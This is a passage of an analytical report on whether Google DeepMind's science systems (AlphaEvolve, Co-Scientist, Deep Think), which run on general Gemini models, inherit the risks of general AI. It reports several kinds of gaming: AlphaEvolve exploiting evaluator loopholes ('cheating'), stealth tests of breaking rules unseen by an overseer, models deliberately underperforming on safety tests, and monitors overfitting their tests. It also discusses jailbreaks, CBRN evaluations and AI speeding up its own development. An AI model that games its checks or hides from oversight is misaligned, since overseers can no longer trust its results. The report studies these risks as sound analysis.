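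AlphaEvolve's evaluator is a separate program, but a scaffold for proofs in ordinary language often has only a model to check them. Such a scaffold can still improve results a great deal. An outside team's pipeline, which verified and refined proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that the same models did far worse without the pipeline.

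In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 13 of the 42 points on its own. The outside team matched Deep Think's official score of 35, the equivalent of five complete solutions, by changing only how it used existing models. But the 13 and the 35 don't come from a single experiment with equal computing time, so extra computation may account for part of the gap.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution* gives a research-level example. Its proof-writing agent, Rethlas, which normally runs on GPT-5.4, correctly proved a result about algebraic groups for which the newer GPT-5.5 Pro produced a completely wrong proof. Rethlas can search about 13.6 million mathematical statements and has a separate agent that checks its proofs. This is only one problem, but here the scaffold around the model more than made up for the model being older.

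The general model is just as important despite these gains. In AlphaEvolve, the scaffold supplies a reliable score, which Gemini lacks. In a pipeline where models write, criticise and repair the proof, the scaffold mostly helps them use their existing abilities better. A narrow system that could write proofs but not criticise them in ordinary language would not benefit in the same way.

### The work of framing a problem

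People had a large part in AlphaEvolve's results. Novikov and colleagues credit Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao with suggesting most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advising on how to present them to the system. For some matrix sizes, the DeepMind researchers also got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

Later users also did a lot of this work. The DeepMind study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe as they used AlphaEvolve for three months. They set up more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each, and many were short trials. One typical participant ran a series of brief experiments on a single problem, changing the set-up each time, before starting runs that lasted several days.

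One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is the equivalent of a flat cut in a space with any number of dimensions. The obvious score for AlphaEvolve's attempts was the number of cuts, but this did not measure how close a failed attempt was to succeeding. The mathematician proposed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges. A member of the DeepMind team then suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search would still favour complete solutions. Gemini could then search for a solution using the scoring method that these two people had worked out.

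Users also had to stop AlphaEvolve from getting high scores through loopholes. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list with a different definition of "length". DeepMind had added an AI critic that looked for known loopholes before a run, but new ones still appeared during the search.

Smith's project shows how much an evaluator can matter. The first version of the search went 49 runs in a row without an accepted improvement. Smith found that the artificial test data did not reflect real performance and that a fault was deleting the detailed feedback before it reached the model. After Smith fixed both problems and made several other changes, including a new prompt, the search found its successful algorithm in ten days. Smith credits the improved infrastructure, but so many things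 changed at once that it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

General models are also starting to do some of the framing. In the DeepMind study, users could describe a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant would write the starting program and the evaluator. One participant said that without this help, "I would have never really gotten anywhere." DeepMind also gave the assistant lessons its experts had learned from months of trial and error, such as how best to set up a kissing number problem. In that case, people discovered the technique, the scaffold stored it, and a general model applied it to new problems.

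The study can't show how well AlphaEvolve would do without expert users. All 11 participants were established mathematicians, and they had an introductory session and a channel for asking the developers questions.

### Can the credit be divided?

It isn't possible to give the model a percentage of the credit. At the Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a third of the marks on its own, and the scaffold helped it solve five of the six problems. Without a model, the scaffold would have earned nothing. The scores are equally consistent with crediting the scaffold for everything above a third and with crediting the model for everything.

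The experiments can measure the effect of replacing one part while the others stay fixed. For circle packing, several quite different models produced almost the same result once they had a good scaffold and a well-designed score. This kind of discovery requires competent programming more than it requires a frontier model. The autocorrelation problems and DeepMind's matrix ablation suggest that the model matters more on harder tasks, but neither shows precisely how much. None of these comparisons covers Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which have no score, so it is much harder to tell whether a change has helped.

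They also don't replace the language model with something truly narrow. Before language models, evolutionary search changed programs using handwritten rules, which Novikov and colleagues describe as hard to design and liable to miss important features of a problem. FunSearch, whose small language models were trained only on code, came closer to a narrow design and still made new discoveries.

A cleaner test would run AlphaEvolve on the same problem with the same evaluator and budget, and change only the model. This is possible because customers can choose which models AlphaEvolve calls and how often it uses each one, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. The nine problems in the CodeEvolve comparison did not include matrix multiplication, so CodeEvolve's success with cheap models provides little evidence about whether those models could have found the 48-multiplication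 method.

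## Which dangers of a general model do these systems carry?

A scientific system that runs on a general model has all of that model's abilities, including many unrelated to the science. AlphaFold 2 can't answer a question about explosives, but Gemini might, unless Google has trained it to refuse. Gemini has the same abilities when a mathematician is using it to pack circles into a square. The danger depends on what information the model can provide, who has access to it, and how much the surrounding software lets it do.

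### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind tests its most capable models against a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version in May 2024 and was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a policy, according to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The current version dates from April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation, in which a model systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high. It also covers models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control.

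For each danger, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need, which it calls a critical capability level. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources so much that the additional expected harm is severe, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 DeepMind added some lower "tracked" levels, including one for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

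Models can improve between full assessments, so DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. When a model reaches this threshold, DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable, DeepMind may move the threshold instead.

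A model that reaches a tracked or critical level for misuse needs safeguards before Google can release it. DeepMind tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. If the model reaches a critical level, DeepMind must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve the release. DeepMind also protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

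A model that reaches a critical level can therefore still be released. Safeguards against misuse are a condition only for releasing the model outside Google, not for internal use or further development. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without a full assessment if the internal body agrees.

The outside review described version 3.1 as an improvement but called the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement. One rule gives DeepMind wide discretion by letting it take into account what other companies have released, on the grounds that one more model adds little risk if a similar one with weaker safeguards is already public. That may be true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising without any of them having to act.

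The framework recognises that a scaffold can make a model more dangerous. DeepMind tries to test its models with the kinds of scaffolds and extra computation that others are likely to add. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on Olympiad problems with a scaffold, so testing the model alone could miss a similar jump in a dangerous ability.

### Deep Think's warning in 2025

When Google released Deep Think to the public in August 2025, it announced that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) left open whether the model had also reached the critical level. As defined at the time, a model at that level could help a poorly resourced attacker significantly with "dual-use scientific protocols", and so give the attacker a substantially better chance of causing mass casualties.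 Dual-use knowledge can be used for good or to cause serious harm.

DeepMind started with multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, and Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on all of them. High scores on such tests are harder to interpret than low ones. A model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, but knowledge alone isn't enough for an attack.

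Experts also graded longer answers to questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get past all the hardest steps. Eight internal and seven external experts then worked through scenarios to assess what an attacker with few resources would need. They estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They judged that it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of the process. This exercise, together with the model's general abilities, was the main reason for the alert.

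The evidence is serious but indirect, consisting largely of estimates by 15 people who disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed even without AI. In interim results, outside testers found some answers specific enough to act on, but also errors that only an expert would notice. Those errors give some protection against a novice attacker, but they also hinder honest scientists, who have to find them just as mathematicians had to find the mistakes in Aletheia's proofs. Google DeepMind added that a real attack would require restricted materials and specialised skills, and would be prone to failure.

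Google released the model with extra safeguards that blocked dangerous answers, limited how many requests a user could make, and automatically flagged suspicious use for human experts, who could have an account disabled. DeepMind had tested Deep Think without these safeguards, so the alert describes what the model could do, and the public product should have been safer. Deep Think also sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9 per cent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions safely, possibly because of the safeguards.

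OpenAI and Anthropic also released models with stronger safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice cause biological harm.

Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. It solved all 13 of DeepMind's medium-difficulty hacking challenges, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

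All this concerns the version Google released to the public, which scored 60.7 per cent on the 2025 Olympiad problems. The version that had won gold two weeks earlier scored 83 per cent.

### From Deep Think to Gemini 4

DeepMind has since changed its definition of the critical level for CBRN. The old definition referred to a mass casualty event and attackers with low resources, while the new one refers to severe harm and includes attackers with medium resources. A result from 2026 therefore doesn't show directly whether Deep Think had reached the critical level in 2025.

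Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model from February 2026, still reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The AI co-mathematician, which topologists use to study finite groups, therefore runs on a model with enough hacking ability to need extra attention.

Google's assessments have also become much longer. The Deep Think card was 20 pages long, while Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has more than 90 pages, including about 12 on CBRN. Google assessed Argon against both the critical and the tracked level, and brought in independent testers. It also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

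The report separately covers Google's tests of how well Argon's safeguards resist jailbreaks involving chemical and biological harm. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. So Google thinks Argon needs protection against this kind of misuse, whether or not it has reached the critical level.

Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), names scientists among the intended users, along with developers, businesses and consumers.

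The risks of Deep Think itself are harder to follow. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed only one card for it, from August 2025. Aletheia used a version from January 2026 that was much better at mathematics. Google may assess later versions together with the Gemini models they run on, but without separate cards it is hard for outsiders to tell how much danger the extra reasoning adds.

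### Screening for harmful research goals

In addition to Gemini's safeguards, Co-Scientist screens research goals, and its developers tested this screen with deliberately harmful requests. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, the agent that reviews hypotheses also checks their safety. This second check matters because a harmless goal can lead to a dangerous idea. For example, a search for a compound that kills cancer cells might turn up a general poison.

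Testing with harmful goals is useful, but it mostly shows whether a system refuses people who reveal what they want. Someone planning harm could describe the work as medical research, perhaps in the same words an honest scientist would use, and the screen has little information about who is making the request.

Co-Scientist's best-known success shows how hard it is to decide which research questions the system should refuse. Penadés's question about how DNA spreads between species of bacteria is valuable to medicine, but the answer also concerns how bacteria become more dangerous. A screen that blocked every question like this would make Co-Scientist useless to many of its intended users.

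A refusal rate means little on its own, because a system that refused every request would get a perfect score. A better test would also include legitimate goals from the same sensitive fields and count how many the system refuses. It would give testers many attempts, since real attackers can rephrase a refused request, and it would examine whole projects as well as single requests.

The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al.) describes the system as built for a "scientist-in-the-loop" and not intended to automate science completely. Having a scientist read each proposal is a good safeguard against mistakes, but it does not protect against a scientist who intends harm.

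### Who can use the systems

By late 2026 Google was offering Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve to individual researchers through a waiting list and to companies through Google Cloud. Google Cloud explains the agents' design and suggests uses such as finding drug targets, but its Co-Scientist page lists no requirements for a customer's training, institution or biosafety arrangements.

A waiting list lets Google see how people use a new system before many have access. It protects less well against misuse, because Google has published how both systems work. Open copies of AlphaEvolve already exist. A capable programmer could build something like Co-Scientist, since it consists largely of instructions to Gemini, which consumers can use. The most important controls are therefore those on Gemini itself: which requests it refuses, what Google monitors, and whether anyone can steal the weights.

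Google can also give different users different levels of access. Its Argon report includes a section on "trusted access" and a scheme called the Fairwind Program. In the AI industry, trusted access usually means giving vetted users abilities that the public doesn't get. For biology this seems more promising than judging a request by its wording, because a university or hospital can confirm who someone is and what they work on.

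### Satisfying the evaluator without solving the problem

The safer-path argument also relies on people being able to check a system's output. An evaluator scores everything AlphaEvolve produces, which should make its output very easy to check. But Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

One of their examples concerns a common requirement in mathematics, that a function must never be negative. An evaluator that works by sampling can test a function at only some of its infinitely many points. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that it tests x² − x at whole numbers. At 0, 1, 2 and 3 the values are 0, 0, 2 and 6, and no whole number gives a negative value. But at x = ½ the value is −¼, so the evaluator accepts a function that breaks the rule.

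Testing more points would catch this function, but another could dip below zero between the new points. AlphaEvolve is quite likely to find such a function if breaking the rule improves the score, because its search programs can try millions of candidates and keep whatever scores best. This can happen without Gemini intending to deceive anyone.

The evaluator can close the gap by using a bound on the function's slope. Suppose the test points are a distance h apart and the slope is never steeper than L in either direction. Every point is then within h/2 of a test point, and the function can't fall by more than Lh/2 over that distance. So if its value is at least Lh/2 at every test point, it can't be negative anywhere. The function x² − x fails this stricter test because its value at 0 is 0.

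AlphaEvolve also exploited set-ups that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. This is more worrying for Co-Scientist and Aletheia, which use a language model as the judge throughout, than for AlphaEvolve.

In pure mathematics the damage is usually small, because people can check the final object again by a different method. Software is harder to check, because a program that schedules jobs in a data centre could pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to include. The output is only as safe as the check, so whoever writes the check has to anticipate the kinds of solution a very persistent search will produce.

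Safety tests are also evaluators, so they have the same weakness. When DeepMind tested Deep Think, its staff read samples of the transcripts to check whether the model had cheated, as other models had on one of the same tests. They found no invalid results.

But even a perfect check protects people only from a system's mistakes and deception. It doesn't stop someone from misusing a correct answer, which is a larger problem. A chemist can confirm that a compound is toxic as easily as that it is a medicine. This risk applies to AlphaFold as much as to Gemini.

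### Specialised biology models have hazards too

AlphaFold 2 is one of the safer biology models, so it would be unfair to compare Gemini's risks with those of AlphaFold 2 alone. Other biology models can help design proteins or DNA, and a tool that designs a useful protein might also design a harmful one. In 2025 researchers used specialised DNA models to design complete, working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and could become medicines, but the work shows that a narrow model can have serious potential for misuse.

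Developers have restricted access to some of these models. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it kept the code private and offered a free web server for non-commercial research. The server allowed only a few predictions a day and a short list of small molecules, so researchers couldn't use it to test new drugs. After many scientists complained that they couldn't check or build on the work, DeepMind released the code in November and let academics apply for the trained network.

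DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, before launching AlphaFold 3. But Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs, and the limits on drug molecules and commercial use protected its business. Those limits are therefore weak evidence that DeepMind considered the model dangerous.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained Evo 2, a DNA model that anyone can download, without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. It left them out for safety, so that the model would be bad at working with them. Such filtering is easier for a narrow model, which learns from one kind of data that developers can sort by species. Google filters Gemini's training data too, but knowledge about dangerous viruses is spread through textbooks and papers that also teach ordinary medicine.

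Gemini's own advantage is that it runs on Google's computers, so Google can monitor it, close accounts and update its safeguards. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developers can do none of these things, and someone with suitable data could train the missing knowledge back in.

The biggest difference is who can use the output. A specialised model returns coordinates or a DNA sequence, which are of little use without training and a laboratory. Gemini explains things in plain language and answers follow-up questions. It can also operate specialised models for people who don't know how, so the two kinds of risk can combine.

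### Breadth, agency and scientific ability

Some of these dangers exist only because the model is general. A mathematician using AlphaEvolve doesn't need a model that can manipulate people or, in most cases, break into computers. Gemini has those abilities because the same model also has to serve programmers and hold conversations. AlphaEvolve's scaffold partly hides them from the user, since it uses Gemini only to generate edits to a program. But Google has to build, protect and release the whole model to offer the service.

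Chemical and biological risk comes from scientific ability, so specialised models carry some of it. Breadth increases the risk, because a model that can help an attacker with many steps is more dangerous than one that is excellent at a single step. DeepMind's experts looked at everything an attacker would need, from start to finish.

Another danger is that a system able to act on its own does something nobody wanted. DeepMind tests for this with tasks that give a model an incentive to misbehave. In one, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the company's rules, as long as an overseer doesn't notice. In 2025 Deep Think solved 1 of 4 such stealth challenges and 3 of 11 that tested whether it could understand and exploit its own situation. DeepMind considered these results well short of the critical level.

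The science systems vary a lot in how much agency they have. AlphaEvolve follows a fixed loop, though it runs code that Gemini has written. Co-Scientist decides what to read and which ideas to pursue, and its newer version has designed a process for a chemical reactor. Google's laboratory agents control a robot while scientists watch. DeepMind's fusion controller also acted on a real machine, but it was fairly safe because it could do nothing else. Agency seems most dangerous when the system can also do many different things.

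For some of the science, Google could avoid much of this danger by using a weaker model. Small open models did about as well as frontier models at packing circles, so a circle-packing tool doesn't need Gemini's knowledge of virology or its skill at hacking. Google can't do this as easily with Co-Scientist, which is useful to biologists because it knows a great deal about disease and can suggest what to try next. The experts who tested Deep Think were worried about much the same abilities.

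## Does the science work speed up general AI?

The safer-path argument holds only if building scientific systems doesn't bring general AI closer. AlphaFold 2 nearly meets that condition, because a program that outputs atomic coordinates can't improve the software that trains Gemini. But Google was already using AlphaEvolve to improve that software when it announced the system in May 2025.

Science work could speed up general AI in three ways. AlphaEvolve could make Google's computers and training software more efficient. Training Gemini on mathematics and code could make it better at everything else. Scientific work could also bring in money or prestige that helps fund larger models. Google has published measurements only for the first.

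### AlphaEvolve on Google's own computers

Google's data centres run on Borg, software that assigns jobs to machines. A scheduler like this wastes capacity if, for example, the jobs on a machine fill its memory but use only half its processors, because no other job will fit. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that helps Borg place jobs better. Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule is ordinary code that engineers can read, so they can predict what it will do and fix it if it goes wrong.

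At Google's size, 0.7 per cent is a lot of computing capacity. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and 0.7 per cent of that is about $1.4 billion. This is only a rough guide to what the rule is worth, since one year's spending isn't the value of all Google's computers. The recovered capacity also serves Search, YouTube and everything else Google runs, and Google has not published how much of it went to AI research.

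AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of a matrix multiplication circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs, removing unnecessary bits. After the new version passed tests showing that it still gave the right results, Google put it into an upcoming chip. By May 2026 engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation, which Jeff Dean described as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Novikov and colleagues don't give a figure for how much faster or cheaper the chips became.

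The most direct contribution to Gemini was a faster kernel. A kernel here is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, and is unrelated to the Lean kernel that checks proofs. Training Gemini involves multiplying enormous matrices, which the kernel splits into pieces small enough for the chip to handle. AlphaEvolve found better ways to split them, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

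AlphaEvolve made the kernel faster by finding a better way to divide up the work. The kernel doesn't use AlphaEvolve's well-known method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, so that mathematical discovery did not help Gemini here.

### How big is the feedback?

The two kernel figures reveal how much of Gemini's training the kernel accounted for. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23 of its old time, or about 81.3 per cent, which is a saving of 18.7 per cent. If the kernel originally took up a share *s* of the total training time, then:

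0.187 × *s* = 0.01

This makes *s* about 0.053, so the kernel took roughly 5 per cent of the training time.

That share also limits the gain from speeding up the kernel. Even if AlphaEvolve made it infinitely fast, training time would fall by only about 5.3 per cent. Further speed-ups of 23 per cent would save less each time, with the second saving about 0.8 per cent of the original training time and the third about 0.7 per cent.

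People who worry about AI improving itself usually imagine a loop in which each improvement makes the next one bigger or quicker. Part of that loop exists here, because Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, and a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better. But a 1 per cent saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day, which seems very unlikely to make the next Gemini noticeably better at writing kernels.

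The 1 per cent figure covers only one kernel in 2025, so it doesn't measure AlphaEvolve's whole contribution. AlphaEvolve has also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another operation central to modern language models, by up to 32.5 per cent, but that was on GPUs, and Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. By 2026 Google was also using AlphaEvolve to improve the building blocks of neural networks and to generate synthetic training data. These uses could affect a model's quality as well as its training speed, but Novikov and colleagues give no results for them.

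Saving engineers' time may matter more than saving computing. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks, and with AlphaEvolve it takes days of automated experiments. In another project, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast-access memory, a job that had taken people months. An engineer who gets an answer in two days can try many more ideas in a year. How much sooner the next Gemini arrives depends on how often its developers were waiting for this kind of work, which Google hasn't published.

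Google also sells AlphaEvolve to other companies, and some use it on their own AI. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That gain is far bigger than Google's 1 per cent, perhaps because Google's specialists had already spent years tuning Gemini's training.

### The same tool for safety

AlphaEvolve can also help make general models safer. Novikov and colleagues list "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among its uses, and they thank several DeepMind safety researchers, including Rohin Shah and Arthur Conmy, for leading applications of the system. They don't describe the mitigations or measure how well they work.

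Monitoring would be a natural use for AlphaEvolve. A monitor is a program that checks people's requests and a model's answers for signs of misuse. Developers can test one on a collection of harmless and harmful conversations, measuring how many harmful ones it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how much computing it needs. Those measurements provide the score that AlphaEvolve requires. As usual, the search could exploit its evaluator, and might find a monitor that does very well on the test conversations but misses a new kind of attack.

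Safety work of this kind may make a release safer and also allow it to happen sooner, because the Frontier Safety Framework makes some releases conditional on safeguards. Such work therefore doesn't simply cancel out the help that AlphaEvolve gives to general AI.

### Does mathematical training improve Gemini in general?

The second way the science work could speed up general AI is through training. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the public version of Deep Think had extra training on theorem-proving, as did the version that won gold at the Olympiad. If this training taught the model to reason more carefully about everything, DeepMind's work on mathematics has directly improved its general AI.

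The science work may well speed up general AI. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answer, so the model gets a reliable reward. Skills such as noticing a contradiction or abandoning a hopeless approach should also be useful in other fields. The Olympiad version's success at programming and its use in physics research are consistent with this.

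But those results don't isolate the effect of the mathematical training, because Deep Think also spends more computation on each problem and started from a strong general model. To measure that effect, DeepMind would have to train two copies of a model, one without the theorem-proving data, and compare them on unrelated work such as legal analysis or planning. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

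Even a clear benefit might not be due to the science programme. Google was under heavy pressure to make Gemini better at programming, so it had commercial reasons to train on code, and probably on mathematics too, regardless of whether mathematicians wanted to use the result.

### Money, prestige and people

AlphaEvolve's paying customers use it for delivery routes, advertising models and chip manufacturing as well as chemistry. Google has not published its revenue from these sales, which is unlikely to cover much of a $205 billion infrastructure bill. In August 2026, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted that the AI industry's overall revenue did not yet justify its spending, The Next Web reported.

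Sekhon also described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build more capable successors, as "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis". If investors are paying for the prospect of AI that improves itself, a system that speeds up the training of its own underlying model is worth more as a demonstration than it earns in sales. This is the best argument that the science work speeds up general AI by attracting investment, but nobody has traced any particular investment to AlphaEvolve or to AlphaFold's Nobel Prize.

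AlphaFold's clearest contribution to Gemini was probably the experience its developers gained. John Jumper, one of those developers, spent part of his last months at DeepMind trying to make Gemini better at coding. He would have learned just as much from building AlphaFold if it had never been used outside the laboratory, so keeping a system narrow does not stop its developers from applying their skills to other systems.

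### Is Gemini already speeding up its own development?

In October and November 2026, Google gave two accounts of this that are hard to fit together.

In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of developing a model, from the first idea to the finished product. Google also found that AI was automating some parts of this process but that people were still involved. According to The News International's summary of the report, AI was writing more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work had risen from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but around 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

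The second account came from Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head, in an interview with the Financial Times published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in just over a month. Ten days earlier, he had said on DeepMind's podcast that AI agents controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini and were using it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). He also acknowledged that DeepMind was still far from a complete loop, in which AI would develop each new generation without people. Google did not disclose how much computing power the agents controlled or how much of Gemini's progress came from automated research.

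Much of this is compatible, because AI can do a great deal of the work without making the whole process much faster. A much faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training for the same reason. Suppose writing code takes 20 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it five times as fast. The coding then takes four days, but the project still takes 84, because the other 80 are spent waiting for experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. The accounts also cover slightly different periods. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon, and agents may have done more of the work on those.

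In October Google found that AI was not significantly speeding up its research as a whole. In November Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head, named self-improvement as a major cause of its "recent gains". If those gains include Argon, as they seem to, the two claims conflict over it, because self-improvement can't be a major cause of a gain without making a significant difference to the pace of research.

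Both accounts came from people with a reason to lean one way. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger, because progress could accelerate to "potentially destabilizing levels" and lead somebody to build or spread other powerful models unsafely. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale *internal* use of models with advanced AI research abilities, since such a model could do damage without being released (Google DeepMind, 2025). The contents list of the current framework, version 3.1, still includes critical levels for this kind of research. A finding of strong acceleration could therefore have meant more work before Google could use its own model. Kavukcuoglu, for his part, was talking to a financial newspaper three months after his colleague Sekhon had explained that investors were counting on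 self-improvement.

The October account deserves more weight because Google published figures on how much of the coding still needed people. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures, and both The News International and Radar Digital paraphrase his claim about the recent gains.

Outside tests also give some support to the October account. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That put Gemini closer to the leading models than at any time since February, though still behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that is catching up can gain a lot from more computing power and better organisation, without help from AI researchers.

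*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested more directly whether AI can invent a new way to train AI. Owen and Bye chose a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked frontier models that had never seen it to discover something equally good. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. At best, they achieved only 15 per cent of the improvement that the human technique produced.

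These were early results from a single technique, and the models have improved since. The results also fit AlphaEvolve's own record. Owen and Bye accept that AI can already optimise a program when somebody has defined what to measure, which is how AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel. Inventing a new training method is more like the mathematical problems that need a deep new idea, which Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was poorly suited to.

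Experts disagree about how to interpret AI's growing part in this work. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, summarises a July 2025 workshop where some saw it as a sign that fully automated AI research was coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control. Others saw it as an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers have always used. A kernel that saves 1 per cent of training time seems to fit the second view. Agents that choose and run experiments for the next Gemini are harder to describe that way, and Google has published much less about them.

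## Does a general model underneath erase the difference between narrow and general?

AlphaFold 2 can do only one job. AlphaEvolve also does one job when someone sets it to pack hexagons, but the Gemini model inside it could instead draft a contract or look for weaknesses in a bank's software. How much this difference matters depends on what people mean by "narrow", and on whether AI becomes dangerous because of what it knows, because of what it does, or only when the two combine.

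### Two meanings of "narrow"

Some systems are narrow because of their training. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, defines narrow AI as AI deliberately trained for one task or a few, which needs retraining for anything new. He compares narrow AI to ordinary software. A top chess program may make moves that nobody could predict, but it will only ever play chess. The range of things a general model can do may itself surprise its developers.

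AlphaFold 2 is narrow in this sense. To give AlphaFold 2 a new ability, DeepMind would have to find suitable data, redesign the network and retrain it, which is roughly how DeepMind built AlphaFold 3.

Other systems do one job because their developers have confined a general model to it. AlphaEvolve's scaffold prompts Gemini only for changes to code. Gemini keeps its other abilities during the run, but the scaffold doesn't use them. Google's access rules also limit who may use the model and for what.

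Removing this kind of limit takes no retraining, because the limit is in the software and the rules around the model, and the model's weights stay as they were. Someone with direct access to Gemini can send it a different prompt, leave out the evaluator, or connect it to a web browser. They can also turn it into an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe how this could work even for a model with no goals of its own:

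1. A program gives the model a goal and asks what an agent would do next to reach it.
2. The program carries out the answer, for example by running some code or sending a message.
3. The program adds the result to the prompt and asks again.

Confinement protects better against accidents than against misuse. If Gemini writes something manipulative during an AlphaEvolve run, the scaffold treats the text as a change to a program, which will probably fail to run. But a person who wants help with a crime has no reason to use AlphaEvolve when the Gemini app is available. In the app, the obstacles are Gemini's training to refuse such requests and Google's monitoring.

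The boundary between a model and its scaffold also moves. *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes abilities that developers first built from several components and later moved into a single model. AlphaGo had separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and AlphaGo Zero combined them. Users once had to prompt language models to reason step by step, and this technique led to OpenAI's o1, which does so unprompted. If models learn to run more of the loop themselves, a safety argument that relies on the scaffold will need rechecking with each new model.

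A confined general model can also produce something narrow in the stricter sense, as ERA did with its forecasting programs. Bengio and colleagues mention another method, distillation, in which developers train a smaller model for one task on the output of a general one. The finished product can be as limited as AlphaFold 2, but developers have to build the general model first.

### Is breadth dangerous without autonomy?

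Aguirre thinks the most acute dangers require a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaGo was brilliant at Go but could do nothing else, and a small language model is general but not very capable. A system with all three, at or above the level of top human experts, could replace people entirely, and he doubts that anyone could control it.

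He wants governments to prevent such systems. Developers who came close to building one would be liable for any harm, even without proof of carelessness, while those who showed their system was narrow, weak or passive would face lighter rules.

Drawing the line there is attractive because people would give up fairly little. Aguirre argues that physicists don't need an AI nuclear physicist, because nuclear physicists already exist and can use better tools. He lists AlphaFold among the narrow systems and says it used a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, and regards this as a real loss.

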